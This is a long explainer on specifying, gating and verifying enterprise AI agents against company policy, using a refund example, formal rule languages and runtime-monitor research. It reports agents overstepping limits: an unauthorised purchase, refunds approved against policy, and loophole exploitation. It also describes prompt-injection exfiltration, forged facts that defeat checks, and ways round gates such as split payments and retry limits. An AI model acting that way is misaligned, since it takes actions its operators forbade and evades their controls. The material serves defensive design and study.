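# Enterprise AI agents: specifying what they should do, verifying that they did it, and the gap between company policy and working controls

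## Telling an agent what to do and checking that it did it

An enterprise AI agent is a language model that a company uses for tasks with several steps, such as settling a customer's complaint or fixing a bug in a program. The model acts by calling software tools, with only limited human direction at each step. Companies write policies that set out what an agent may, must and must not do. A policy has no effect until someone turns it into instructions and limits for the agent, and the company cannot know whether these work until someone checks what the agent did. Engineers have long divided this work into specification, verification and validation, all of which are harder for agents than for ordinary software.

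### What makes up an agent

An agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot stops after producing an answer. The agent plans, acts, takes in the result, adjusts and continues until it finishes or needs a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, illustrates the loop with receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt and files it in the company's expense system. When the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again, a step no programmer wrote in advance.

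A model alone can only produce text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, structured requests that name a tool and supply its arguments, such as the amount, account and order for a payment. The harness, the software around the model, gives the model its context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Without the harness, a request to pay $240 would not result in a payment. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* therefore uses "agent" for the model plus everything around it that lets it act.

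Permissions decide which tool calls take effect. In some of its products, Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that an agent can read a calendar freely but must get approval before sending an invitation. A model may misread a written instruction to check first, or give it too little weight, but the software applies these settings whatever text the model produces.

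A company therefore has to test the model and the harness around it together. United Nations University argues that a strong model can do badly on long tasks if it lacks scoped permissions and ways to recover, while a weaker model can be more dependable in a harness that limits destructive actions and keeps a record. A retailer that buys a well-tested model and connects it to its own payment system has built a new, untested agent.

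The share of companies running agents depends heavily on what counts as running them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. These figures are self-reported, and Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* gives reason to read them cautiously. Three-quarters of enterprise leaders told Forrester that they were adopting agents, but only a small minority had them in meaningful production beyond what it calls "agentish" chatbots.

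### Specification, verification and validation

Specification means stating what the agent should do, precisely enough that someone could check whether it did. Verification means checking whether the agent's behaviour matches that statement. Validation means checking whether the statement describes what the company wanted.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define verification formally in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. An agent receives a task and produces a plan π, a finite sequence of actions a₁, a₂, … aₙ, most of them tool calls. The company's requirement is written as a property φ, for instance that authentication must come before any access to data. Verification means determining whether π ⊨ φ, read "the plan satisfies the property", and can happen before, during or after execution. They score an agent by its safe success rate, the share of all tasks that it completes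 correctly while satisfying φ. An agent that refuses every valid refund therefore scores zero, even though it breaks no rule about payments.

That formula doesn't test whether φ was a sensible requirement, so an agent can score perfectly against a bad rule. Only the people who own the policy can find out that the rule is bad.

Any one part of this work can fail even when the others are done well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a specification failure found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of tests for agents that work at a computer's command line. A task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it at one particular file path. An agent could write a working script, save it somewhere reasonable and fail. The task writers knew which path they wanted and the tests checked for it, but the instructions left it out.

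*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an unauthorised purchase by Operator, an OpenAI agent, among recent incidents. Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before buying, but did not. This was a verification failure, because there was little wrong with the requirement and no check stopped the payment.

Klarna, a payments company, is an example of a validation problem. It had turned to chatbots, which were cheaper than people, for customer service. Its chief executive later said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (Fortune, 2025). This is one executive's account, and Klarna's chatbots may not all have been full agents, but the same mistake is easy to make with agents. A system can meet its target while the target leaves out something the company cares about.

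Some cases are hard to classify as success or failure. On a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 solved a booking problem by exploiting a loophole it found in the airline's policy. The test marked the run as a failure. Anthropic considers the solution better for the user than the one the test expected, and may well be right, though an airline might object to an agent exploiting loopholes in its policy. Checking the agent's behaviour against the written policy won't settle that disagreement, because the two sides disagree about the policy's wording.

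### Why agents widen the difference

In conventional software, a programmer translates a 30-day refund limit once into a comparison between two dates. The programmer can make a mistake, and the limit itself can be a bad idea, but the same order with the same dates takes the same branch on every run. A test that passes today is therefore good evidence of how the code will behave tomorrow. Safety engineers rely heavily on this consistency. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically.

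An agent usually gets the 30-day limit as a sentence. The model processes that sentence afresh on every run, along with whatever the customer has written and the tools have returned, and it normally picks its output with some randomness. The programmer translated the rule into behaviour once, but the model does it thousands of times a day with nobody looking.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as looking up contacts and scheduling meetings, and ran each task ten times per model. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, runs of the same task scored 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for the arguments in those calls. Final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so a test that checks for exact wording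 is nearly useless.

Vague instructions reduced agreement on arguments from 0.72 on clearly specified tasks to 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous ones, a larger effect than switching models had. This is fairly good news for a company, since rewriting an instruction is easier than waiting for a better model.

Variation in arguments had no significant link with whether the agent got the task right, and Yagubyan attributes much of it to equivalent wordings, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next. This is less reassuring for refunds, where one of the arguments is the amount of money. The study is also small, the work of one independent researcher, and its models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old.

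Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. The score is 1 if the agent succeeds on every run and 0 if it succeeds on half of them. For overall consistency, they average this with measures of how much the agent's actions and resource use vary between runs. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, shows overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on another.

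A high score would not be enough either, because a task that fails on every run also scores 1. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves (2026)*, which covers 8,000 runs, found 61 pairs of a model and a hard question in which the model behaved consistently. Of these, 52 were marked wrong, although the scoring method seems to account for some of them.

One successful demonstration shows that an agent can follow a rule, but a company with thousands of customers needs to know how often it does. Anthropic calculates that if an agent handles a task correctly 75% of the time, its chance of doing so three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%.

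### One refund, from rule to correction

Take an invented retailer whose agent handles refunds under four rules:

1. Verify the customer's identity before opening an order.
2. Refund only within 30 days of delivery.
3. Get a human's approval for any refund above $200.
4. Get the customer's explicit confirmation before paying.

A customer writes to ask for $240 back on an item delivered 20 days ago.

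The retailer is made up, but the risk is real. According to Digital Today, IBM vice president Suja Viswesan described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. Pointing to its four rules afterwards wouldn't help the retailer much. In *Technology Innovation Institute*, a commentary in Fortune, Aaraj (2026) imagines a finance agent whose policy limits it to approved records and tools and has it escalate certain decisions. She observes that the policy "is not evidence that any of that happened". Aaraj heads an institute that works on secure systems, so she has some stake in the demand for proof, but her point is valid regardless. The retailer needs controls, meaning anything that makes a policy hold in practice, and many companies have weaker controls than their policies describe.

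Twenty days is within the limit and $240 is above the approval threshold, so the agent should refund the customer once it has verified their identity and obtained both the approval and the confirmation. To make this checkable, the retailer has to specify where each fact comes from. The delivery date should come from the carrier's record, not the customer's message. The $200 threshold should apply to the whole order, because otherwise the agent could avoid needing approval by making two payments of $120. The confirmation rule is the least precise of the four, and the retailer may never have decided whether "I want my $240 back" counts as explicit confirmation.

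A **gate** is an automatic control that decides whether an action may go ahead before it takes effect. Suppose the agent issues a tool call to pay $240. The identity check is complete and the delivery date is within the limit, but there is no approval, so the gate holds the payment and sends the request to a supervisor, who approves it. The gate also checks for the customer's confirmation, but it accepts a "confirmed" field in the tool call that the agent filled in itself, and lets the payment through.

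**An outcome check tests whether the task ended in the right state.** The agent's message telling the customer that the refund is on its way is weak evidence of that. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the test is whether a reservation exists in the database. The retailer checks its payment ledger, which shows one refund of $240 to the right account, so the run passes. It would have passed with or without a real confirmation, since the ledger entry is the same in both cases. To find out whether there was a real confirmation, the retailer needs a process check, which tests the steps the agent took. That requires the trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, tool calls, results and outputs.

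**Monitoring** checks what the agent is doing across all its cases. Nobody at the retailer can read every trace, but an automatic monitor can pick out the unusual ones. Here it searches for payments where the customer sent no message after the agent stated the amount. It finds the $240 refund and a few hundred others.

**Human review** can check whether a rule says what the company meant. A reviewer reads the trace and sees that the agent treated the customer's opening request as the confirmation. The supervisor's approval didn't catch this because the supervisor had looked only at the amount, not the conversation. The rule's wording allows the agent's reading, so the reviewer asks whoever owns the refund policy. The owner decides that the retailer had always wanted the customer to say yes after the agent stated the final amount and where the money would go. This check is called validation,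 and it happened here only because somebody read the trace. The reviewer might well ask next whether $200 is the right threshold.

**Correction** means changing what failed and checking that the change worked. This customer wanted the money and was entitled to it, so the retailer has nothing to recover, but the next customer might have preferred an exchange. The retailer rewrites the confirmation rule and changes the gate so that it accepts only a confirmation the customer gives directly, through a button the agent cannot press. It also keeps the $240 request as a test case, much as Anthropic advises teams to do with user-reported failures. It runs the test many times, because a single pass would show only that the new version can get it right.

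## Turning a written policy into rules that software can check

The retailer's first confirmation rule failed even though the gate worked as programmed, because the software didn't test for what the policy's owner meant. Every clause of a policy has to be translated into something software can test, and most of the effort goes into deciding what the clause means in cases its author never considered.

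### From a clause to a rule

The translator first splits the policy into clauses that each require or forbid one thing. Sentences that look simple often contain several requirements. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a military medical evacuation rule that an aircraft flying under the protective medical marking may carry nothing outside its medical function. To check this rule, software needs the aircraft's position, the history of its marking and the free-text notes on its manifest. The notes are needed because they may mention ammunition when the cargo field reads only "cargo". Kekatos and colleagues therefore split a clause into parts about place, timing and text, and check each part separately.

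Next, the translator lists the facts that each clause depends on and decides where the software should get them. The retailer's list might look like this:

| Clause | Facts needed | Source | What the rule has to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before opening an order | Who the customer is, whose order it is | Login system, order database | Earlier steps in the conversation |
| Refund only within 30 days of delivery | Delivery date, today's date | Carrier's record, system clock | The present payment only |
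| Human approval above $200 | Amount, earlier refunds, approvals | Payment ledger, approval system | Every earlier refund on the order |
| Explicit confirmation before paying | What the customer saw, then agreed to | Log of the confirmation button | Earlier steps, and who produced them |

The last column largely settles what form the rule should take. The identity clause is about order in time, so it calls for a temporal formula. Applied to payments, it becomes "no refund before identity is verified":

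G ( refund(c) → O verified(c) )

Here c stands for a customer. The term refund(c) is true at a step where the agent tries to refund c, and verified(c) is true at a step where the login system confirms who c is. The arrow means "if … then". O, short for "once", means "at this step or an earlier one". G, short for "globally", means that the part in brackets must hold at every step of the run. The whole formula means that whenever the agent tries to refund a customer, the login system must have confirmed that customer's identity at that step or earlier.

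The letter c is easy to overlook, but without it, verifying Alice would unlock a refund for Bob. If the retailer wants verification to expire, it can put a time limit on O, such as 30 minutes. Kekatos and colleagues do this for launch approvals. They also warn that one tool call often makes several facts true at once, and a monitor that counts each fact as a separate moment will get its time limits wrong without raising an error.

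The formula is correct for refunds but doesn't cover the whole clause. The retailer's policy forbids opening an order before verification, and an agent could read out a stranger's delivery address without issuing a refund. The retailer also needs the same formula with open_order(c) in place of refund(c).

The $200 clause looks simpler. The retailer wants the threshold to apply to the whole order, but the obvious formula limits a single payment:

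pay(o, x) ∧ x > 200 → approved(o)

In words, if the agent pays amount x on order o, and (∧) x is more than 200, then somebody must have approved the payment. A single payment of $240 needs approval. But if the agent pays $120 twice on the same order, neither payment is more than $200, so the rule holds both times. The customer has received $240 without a supervisor seeing the case, and the log shows no violation. The agent might do this without trying to evade the rule, for example because the order contained two items and it paid for each separately.

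The better version limits the total refunded on the order:

pay(o, x) ∧ paid(o) + x > 200 → approved(o, paid(o) + x)

Here paid(o) is the sum already refunded on order o. The first $120 refund brings the total to $120 and goes through. The second would bring it to $240, so it needs an approval for $240. The approval includes the amount because otherwise a supervisor's approval of $210 would also cover $900 later.

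The software should take paid(o) from the payment ledger. If it adds up only the payments in the current conversation, the customer can come back tomorrow for the other $120. The ledger should include pending payments, because otherwise the software could calculate a total of zero in each of two simultaneous conversations. Even then, a customer with three orders can collect $200 on each without approval. The retailer may be happy with that, but somebody should decide whether to allow it.

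The translator then tests the rule on examples: a refund of exactly $200 (allowed because it isn't "above" $200), two payments of $120 in one conversation, the same two payments a day apart, and a $240 refund with approval. Some examples should be refunds the policy allows, since a rule that blocks everything would pass any test made up only of forbidden refunds.

Finally, the policy's owner reviews the result. Most owners can't read a temporal formula and shouldn't have to. Showing them cases with the rule's verdicts works better: "A customer received $120 on Monday and $120 on Tuesday, and nobody approved either payment. Is that all right?" The owner can answer in seconds, and the answer would have revealed the flaw in the single-payment version of the rule.

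### What different kinds of rule can express

The simplest kind of rule can be checked using only the current call. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses a language called Cedar for such rules on its platform for running agents, and recommends it because people can read it and software can analyse it. The 30-day limit fits this form well. The order total also fits if another system keeps the records and supplies paid(o) as an already calculated number.

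If nothing else keeps a history of the agent's actions, the rule language has to. AWS released a second language, Dogwood, for this purpose in August 2026. Unlike Cedar's rules, Dogwood's can depend on what the agent has already done, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists rate limits, prerequisites, required orderings and cumulative effects among the supported policies. The identity clause is a prerequisite, and the split refund is a cumulative effect.

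Kekatos and colleagues argue that detecting most serious violations requires looking at an agent's earlier actions, because a single tool call rarely breaks a rule by itself. In their simulations, checking place, timing and text together stopped every attack, while checking only one or two of them let a substantial share through. Because they designed the scenarios themselves, the perfect score deserves less weight than the difference between using all three checks and using only some of them.

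A history of calls still doesn't show where a piece of data came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system called FORGE to keep track of this. FORGE records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, and links each one to the later events it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, an established language for database queries. This one stops an agent from leaking secrets after reading a malicious document:

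`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". FORGE blocks action a if the action sends something outside the company, has been influenced by untrusted input, and carries secret data. Further rules define "tainted" as untrusted input and anything that depends on something tainted. Because that definition refers to itself, the label follows the data through any number of steps.

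The retailer could use such a rule to accept only confirmations that trace back to the customer's own button press. But a blanket ban on tainted payments would stop all refunds, because every refund depends on a customer's message, which is untrusted input.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of choice by running two policies in the same engine on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. One policy forbade consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted content. The other checked whether the user had requested the action and where its target came from. Both kept the attack success rate below 1%, compared with 14.1% when the agent had only a repeated reminder of the user's request. The more specific policy nearly doubled the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 33.2% to 62.5%, but this was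 still below the 83.7% it completed with the reminder alone. All conditions used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Datalog also treats anything the software cannot derive as false, which can cause errors when translating a policy into rules. This is convenient for approvals, since a missing record means no approval. But two rules that mean much the same in English can give different results when the carrier has no delivery date on file. "Deny the refund if delivery was more than 30 days ago" doesn't block the refund, because the software can't show that 30 days have passed. "Allow the refund only if delivery was within the last 30 days" does block it.

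### What a proof covers

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the rules deny it, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the facts it receives are accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover the quality of the rules. Two other systems try to prove properties of the rules themselves.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the policy as a short computer program, together with conditions that the program must satisfy. The system first looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user to resolve them. It then generates test cases and revises the program until it passes them. Last, a separate verification tool tries to prove a statement of the form

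{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold when program p starts, p will finish and the conditions C_post will hold. When the proof fails, the tool returns an error or a counterexample and the language model tries again, up to a set limit.

Suppose the retailer used VeriGuard for its $200 clause. Program p would take an amount and an approval, and C_post might be "if p allows the payment, then the amount is at most $200 or the approval is present". The proof would succeed, but two $120 payments could still go through without approval. A language model writes both the program and the conditions from the same request, so a single misreading can end up in both. The clarifying questions are the main protection against this, but they only work if someone answers them. When no user is available, VeriGuard picks the most plausible reading.

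Another gap appears when the agent is running, because a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the values that p needs. If one of these values is "confirmed", the model may read "I want my $240 back" and fill in "true". The retailer would then repeat its original mistake even though the proof still holds.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, tackle agents that type commands into a computer, where a command's text may not reveal what it will do. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, watches the requests it makes to the operating system, and converts them into simple abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". It keeps a sensitivity label on every file. A simplified rule allows an upload only if

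σ[src, content] ⊑ Public

where σ looks up the label on the source file's content and ⊑ means "is no more restricted than". In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report, then copies a confidential server inventory over it, then runs the identical upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the label travelled with the copy.

Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that it has seven properties. For example, an agent that starts without secret data never gets any into its working context, and an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can't obtain administrator privileges. The proofs cover every possible sequence of abstract actions, however long, which testing can't do. Lean checks each step, so the proofs are no less reliable because a language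 model helped write them.

The conversion from real commands to abstract actions has no such proof. If Tether misses a copy, the label doesn't travel and the theorem applies to a sequence of events that didn't occur. The team tested the conversion by generating random file operations and comparing the actions Tether inferred with the correct ones. They also had an AI attack the system. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of fixes. One of the gaps involved hard links, which give a single file two names. The proofs also take the labels as given, so somebody still has to mark the inventory as confidential. Nobody can prove that the seven properties are the ones a company cares about.

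On two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks it could model and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. The attack count excludes runs it could not model, such as those with background processes or database queries. The team also refined its policy on runs from the benchmarks, so I expect more false alarms on unfamiliar work. They compare writing such a policy to writing practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, which took around five years.

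### How often translation goes wrong

In their review, Dantas and colleagues conclude that specification is the bottleneck in using formal methods to make agents safe. They searched six databases in May 2026, screened 71 records, included 38 studies, and rated their confidence in each main finding. Across the studies of temporal logic, more than 90% of the formulas that language models produced from English were valid, but a valid formula can still state the wrong rule. For example, G(verified(c) → O refund(c)) is valid, but it would make the retailer refund customers before verifying them.

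In the Planetarium benchmark, a model translates a description of a planning problem into a formal planning language, and software checks whether the result is equivalent to the correct answer. GPT-4o's output was valid 96.1% of the time but correct 24.8% of the time. The best model with extra training for the task produced correct output 34.2% of the time.

These numbers are out of date, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and current models are far stronger. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one benchmark in a narrow domain, and planning problems are quite different from refund policies. The review is also incomplete. One person did the original screening, and when three team members repeated the search in September, they agreed on 11 relevant studies that the review didn't include, ten of which had been available in May.

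FORGE offers more recent but indirect evidence. Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail policies of τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, into Datalog. Each policy has hundreds of lines on matters such as bookings and refunds. With the rules in force, the average share of tasks that three recent models completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. Rules that were much too strict would have blocked valid actions and lowered these figures, but the figures might not reveal rules that were too lax.

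To catch errors, Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the text has at least one rule (coverage) and that every rule has a basis in the text (faithfulness). Both checks are worthwhile, but the single-payment version of the $200 rule would pass them. Dantas and colleagues favour asking the user about ambiguous wording or breaking long requirements into smaller ones, and report that these methods reduce errors but don't eliminate them.

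The claim about the bottleneck is more convincing than the percentages behind it. Better gates and proofs make it more certain that a rule is always followed, but they don't correct a rule that is wrong.

### Clauses that resist translation

Some policies contradict themselves. Suppose the retailer also promises to refund faulty goods at any time, and a toaster fails 45 days after delivery. The promise requires a refund, but the 30-day rule forbids it. Palumbo and colleagues point out that software can search Datalog rules for such contradictions before deployment. If nobody runs that check, FORGE and Tether both apply the denial over the permission. This is sensible for security, but here it means an engineer's choice of default determines whether the customer gets a refund. The policy's owner should make that choice, and the translator should write it into the 30-day rule as an exception.

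Omissions are harder to find. The retailer's four clauses never specify where the money should go, so an agent could send it to any card the customer names. FORGE's rules for the retail benchmark track the original payment method for a similar reason. The effect of an omission depends on the software's default. If the software allows anything the rules don't forbid, nobody notices the omission until someone takes advantage of it. If it denies anything the rules don't permit, legitimate customers get stuck and complain, which is more annoying but lets the retailer find out sooner.

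A clause can also be clear but impossible to enforce by blocking actions. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is an example. However long a customer has waited, the answer might still come, so no record of events so far can show a breach. Sistla and colleagues list such requirements among the things Tether cannot enforce. The retailer could instead promise an answer within two days, which would make a breach detectable, but blocking the agent's actions still wouldn't produce the answer.

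Other clauses depend on judgment, with wording such as "reasonable" or "in the customer's interest". A translator can replace "offer a reasonable goodwill credit" with "offer up to $30". The new clause is checkable, but its meaning has changed, because a reasonable credit for a ruined wedding order is more than $30 and far more than one for a late pair of socks. The alternative is to keep the original wording and have a person or a judge model (a language model that assesses an agent's work) apply it case by case.

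The main argument for judgement is that people often write vague clauses on purpose, because they can't list every case in advance. Some violations can also be detected only by reading the content. For example, malicious code in a file that the agent has permission to edit doesn't break any rule about files. Sistla and colleagues found that detecting the attack required reading content in 28.2% of the runs they examined on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other.

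The argument against relying on judgement is that it is inconsistent and hard to test. The team that built Tether tried Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent that uses a language model to review commands, on the attacks Tether had blocked. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of them with its default instructions. When the team gave it Tether's policy as text, false alarms fell from 9.7% to 3.5%, but it caught only 89.2% of the attacks, in part because it sometimes allowed connections to addresses that weren't on the approved list. Its verdict on the same run could also change from one attempt to the next. The comparison comes from the makers of a rival system, and it counts most heavily against using a judge model for clauses that a rule could handle, such as checking an address against a list, which is trivial for ordinary software. A person may be a better judge of what is reasonable, but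 is slower and costs more.

For the cases in between, Kekatos and colleagues suggest a monitor with four possible verdicts instead of two, so that a component with an uncertain result cannot issue a definite refusal. A retailer could likewise send uncertain cases to a person.

For most vague clauses, I think it's best to let a model or a person use judgement within limits that a rule enforces. The retailer's agent could decide whether a goodwill credit is reasonable, up to $30 per order and $60 per customer per year, and a supervisor would decide on anything larger. The rule can't check whether a credit is reasonable, but it limits how much the agent can give away if it judges badly.

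## Checking each action before it takes effect

A $30 limit on goodwill credits protects the retailer only if software, called a gate, applies it before the customer receives the money.

### How a gate reaches a decision

When the agent asks to pay the $240 refund, the harness passes the tool call to the gate instead of running it immediately.

A gate doesn't have to check every action. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate called JevAct that runs only when the agent tries to change a record or is about to give up on helping the customer. Letting other actions through unchecked saves time. The retailer couldn't copy this exactly, because its identity rule also covers opening an order, which doesn't change a record and so wouldn't be checked.

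The gate then collects the facts its rules need, because a good rule can be useless without them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark through five general rules, one of which forbids payments without an earlier approval. The rules flagged 70.1% of the attacks that had succeeded, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs. In banking, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the payment rule prohibited every payment.

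Forged facts are a worse problem. Kekatos and colleagues also tried a simple check on the source of details such as a payee's account. An attacker who planted a single line in the data could defeat the check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The check worked again once it accepted details only from the lookup that had produced them.

Once the gate has the facts, it evaluates its rules and then allows the call, denies it, holds it until a person decides (as the retailer's gate does above $200), or sends it back to the agent with a correction. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a correction might be a note that the user ID is missing. The agent then revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

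When a check blocks an action, the wording of the correction matters because the model will act on it. If the message is only "Refused", the agent has to guess what was wrong. If it is "Payments above $200 need approval", the agent might split the payment to keep each part under the limit. "Refunds on this order would reach $240 and no supervisor has approved that" is better because the agent can work out that it needs a supervisor to approve the total.

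### Fixed rules and judge models

A gate can evaluate a tool call with ordinary code, a judge model, or both. Code is far faster. *NOMOS* (2026) compared the two on airline customer-service tasks. Fixed rules took an average of 3 microseconds per decision and needed no model calls, while the judge model needed 347 calls over 250 simulated conversations, one for each attempt to change a record.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured the delay that gates add to agents acting in a simulated physical environment. Pure rules added practically no time per task, and gates that made a single model call for each check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. Designs that relied on a language model for several steps added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds. The slowest, RoboSafe, is classed as rule-based, but it has a language model reason about every small action first. A company comparing products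 should ask how many model calls each decision takes, regardless of how the vendor labels the method.

Code also gives the same verdict whenever it gets the same facts. If a rule is wrong, the code repeats the same wrong verdict, so *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing rules on scenarios that somebody else wrote. Judge models can change their verdict between attempts, as Anthropic's Auto Mode did in tests by Tether's makers. They also have biases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists leniency, ranking faults in the wrong order of severity, and rejecting a correct answer because of its wording. It offers a partial remedy for leniency and no mechanical remedy for the other two.

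Judge models are useful because they can interpret what a customer says. Code can't determine whether "fine, I suppose, if that's all you can do" is a confirmation. JevAct therefore uses code to calculate dates, amounts and counts from the tool records, and a judge model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. The judge returns a probability for each answer, and JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.

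With that threshold, the gate counts a refund as confirmed even if the judge estimates a 10% chance that the customer confirmed it. This avoids interrupting the agent over every doubt, but for payments a retailer would probably want the gate to require strong evidence that the customer said yes.

The code check and the LLM judge will sometimes disagree. In the design from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, code can reject a call that the judge has approved, but the judge cannot approve a call that code has rejected. This makes sense for the $200 limit, since nothing a customer writes should waive it. It also means a second check can only add refusals. If code wrongly refuses 3% of valid calls and the judge wrongly refuses a different 3%, together they refuse 6% of valid calls.

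### When the gate itself fails

A gate can stop working if its server crashes or any model it depends on times out. It fails open if actions go ahead while it isn't working, and fails closed if they stop.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps confidential data from leaving a company through coding agents, fails closed. It blocks if its model takes longer than 10 seconds, the connection fails, or the reply is unreadable or not one of the permitted verdicts. The paper's rationale is that nobody can undo a leak, whereas a false alarm only annoys a developer.

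Failing closed can also do harm. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot controller that halts all actions when its gate stops responding, and acknowledges that this could cause failures when time is short. Similarly, if an agent that freezes stolen bank cards has a gate that crashes and fails closed, the agent can't freeze the card and the thief can keep spending. A company therefore has to choose whether each kind of action should fail open or closed, based on whether it would be worse for the action to happen wrongly or not at all. The retailer's refunds should fail closed, because a customer can wait an hour for $240.

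A working gate may still lack the information needed to determine what a call would do. *LEANGUARD* (2026) also fails closed in this case, for example on a market order without a price or a tool that nobody has reviewed. It stopped 15,291 calls on harmless tasks. Of these, 61.7% lacked authority or approval, which its designers expected because they had given the agents read-only access. A company that wants its gate to fail closed has to describe its tools and permissions in some detail first, or the gate will stop a lot of ordinary work.

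A retry limit can cause a gate to let actions through unchecked, even when everything is working as designed. JevAct discards two flagged attempts to change a record, then carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it. This keeps a mistaken gate from trapping the agent in a loop, and on a benchmark the worst outcome is a lower score. If the agent handled real payments, however, it could get a forbidden one through by trying three times. When the limit is reached, the system should refuse the action or hand it over to a person.

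### The Verifier Tax

Blocking a bad action doesn't complete the customer's task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens after a block, using τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer and uses tools to read and change a database. A task succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

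The study tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks in three architectures. In Tool-Calling, the agent's calls ran immediately. In Triad, a planner chose the next step, an actor wrote the call and a verifier approved or rejected it. Triad-Safety added the policy's rules to the verifier's instructions. In both Triad architectures, one model played all three roles. Each model attempted every task three times in each architecture, for a total of 2,970 runs.

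After a rejection, the actor received the verifier's reason and could try again. After three rejections in one turn, the harness accepted the last proposal anyway, so this gate also failed open.

An audit script looked for three kinds of violation: changing a record before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, and using an identifier that the agent had made up. For each run i, let Rᵢ be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the run contained at least one violation and 0 otherwise. Over n runs, the rates of success (SR), safe success (SSR) and unsafe success (USR) are:

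SR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ

SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

USR = SR − SSR

Five invented runs of the retailer's agent show how this works:

| What happened | R | V | R(1 − V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund, all rules followed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct refund, customer never confirmed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct refund, agent made up the customer's ID | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent refused a valid refund | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong amount, customer never confirmed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

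Three of the five runs succeeded, so SR is 60%. Only the first succeeded safely, so SSR is 20%, and the other two successes make USR 40%. The last run broke a rule but doesn't count towards USR, because the task failed. If a gate had stopped the payment in that run, none of the three rates would have changed.

Sah and colleagues obtained these results, with the overall success rate before the slash and the safe success rate after it:

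| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling (no verifier) | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

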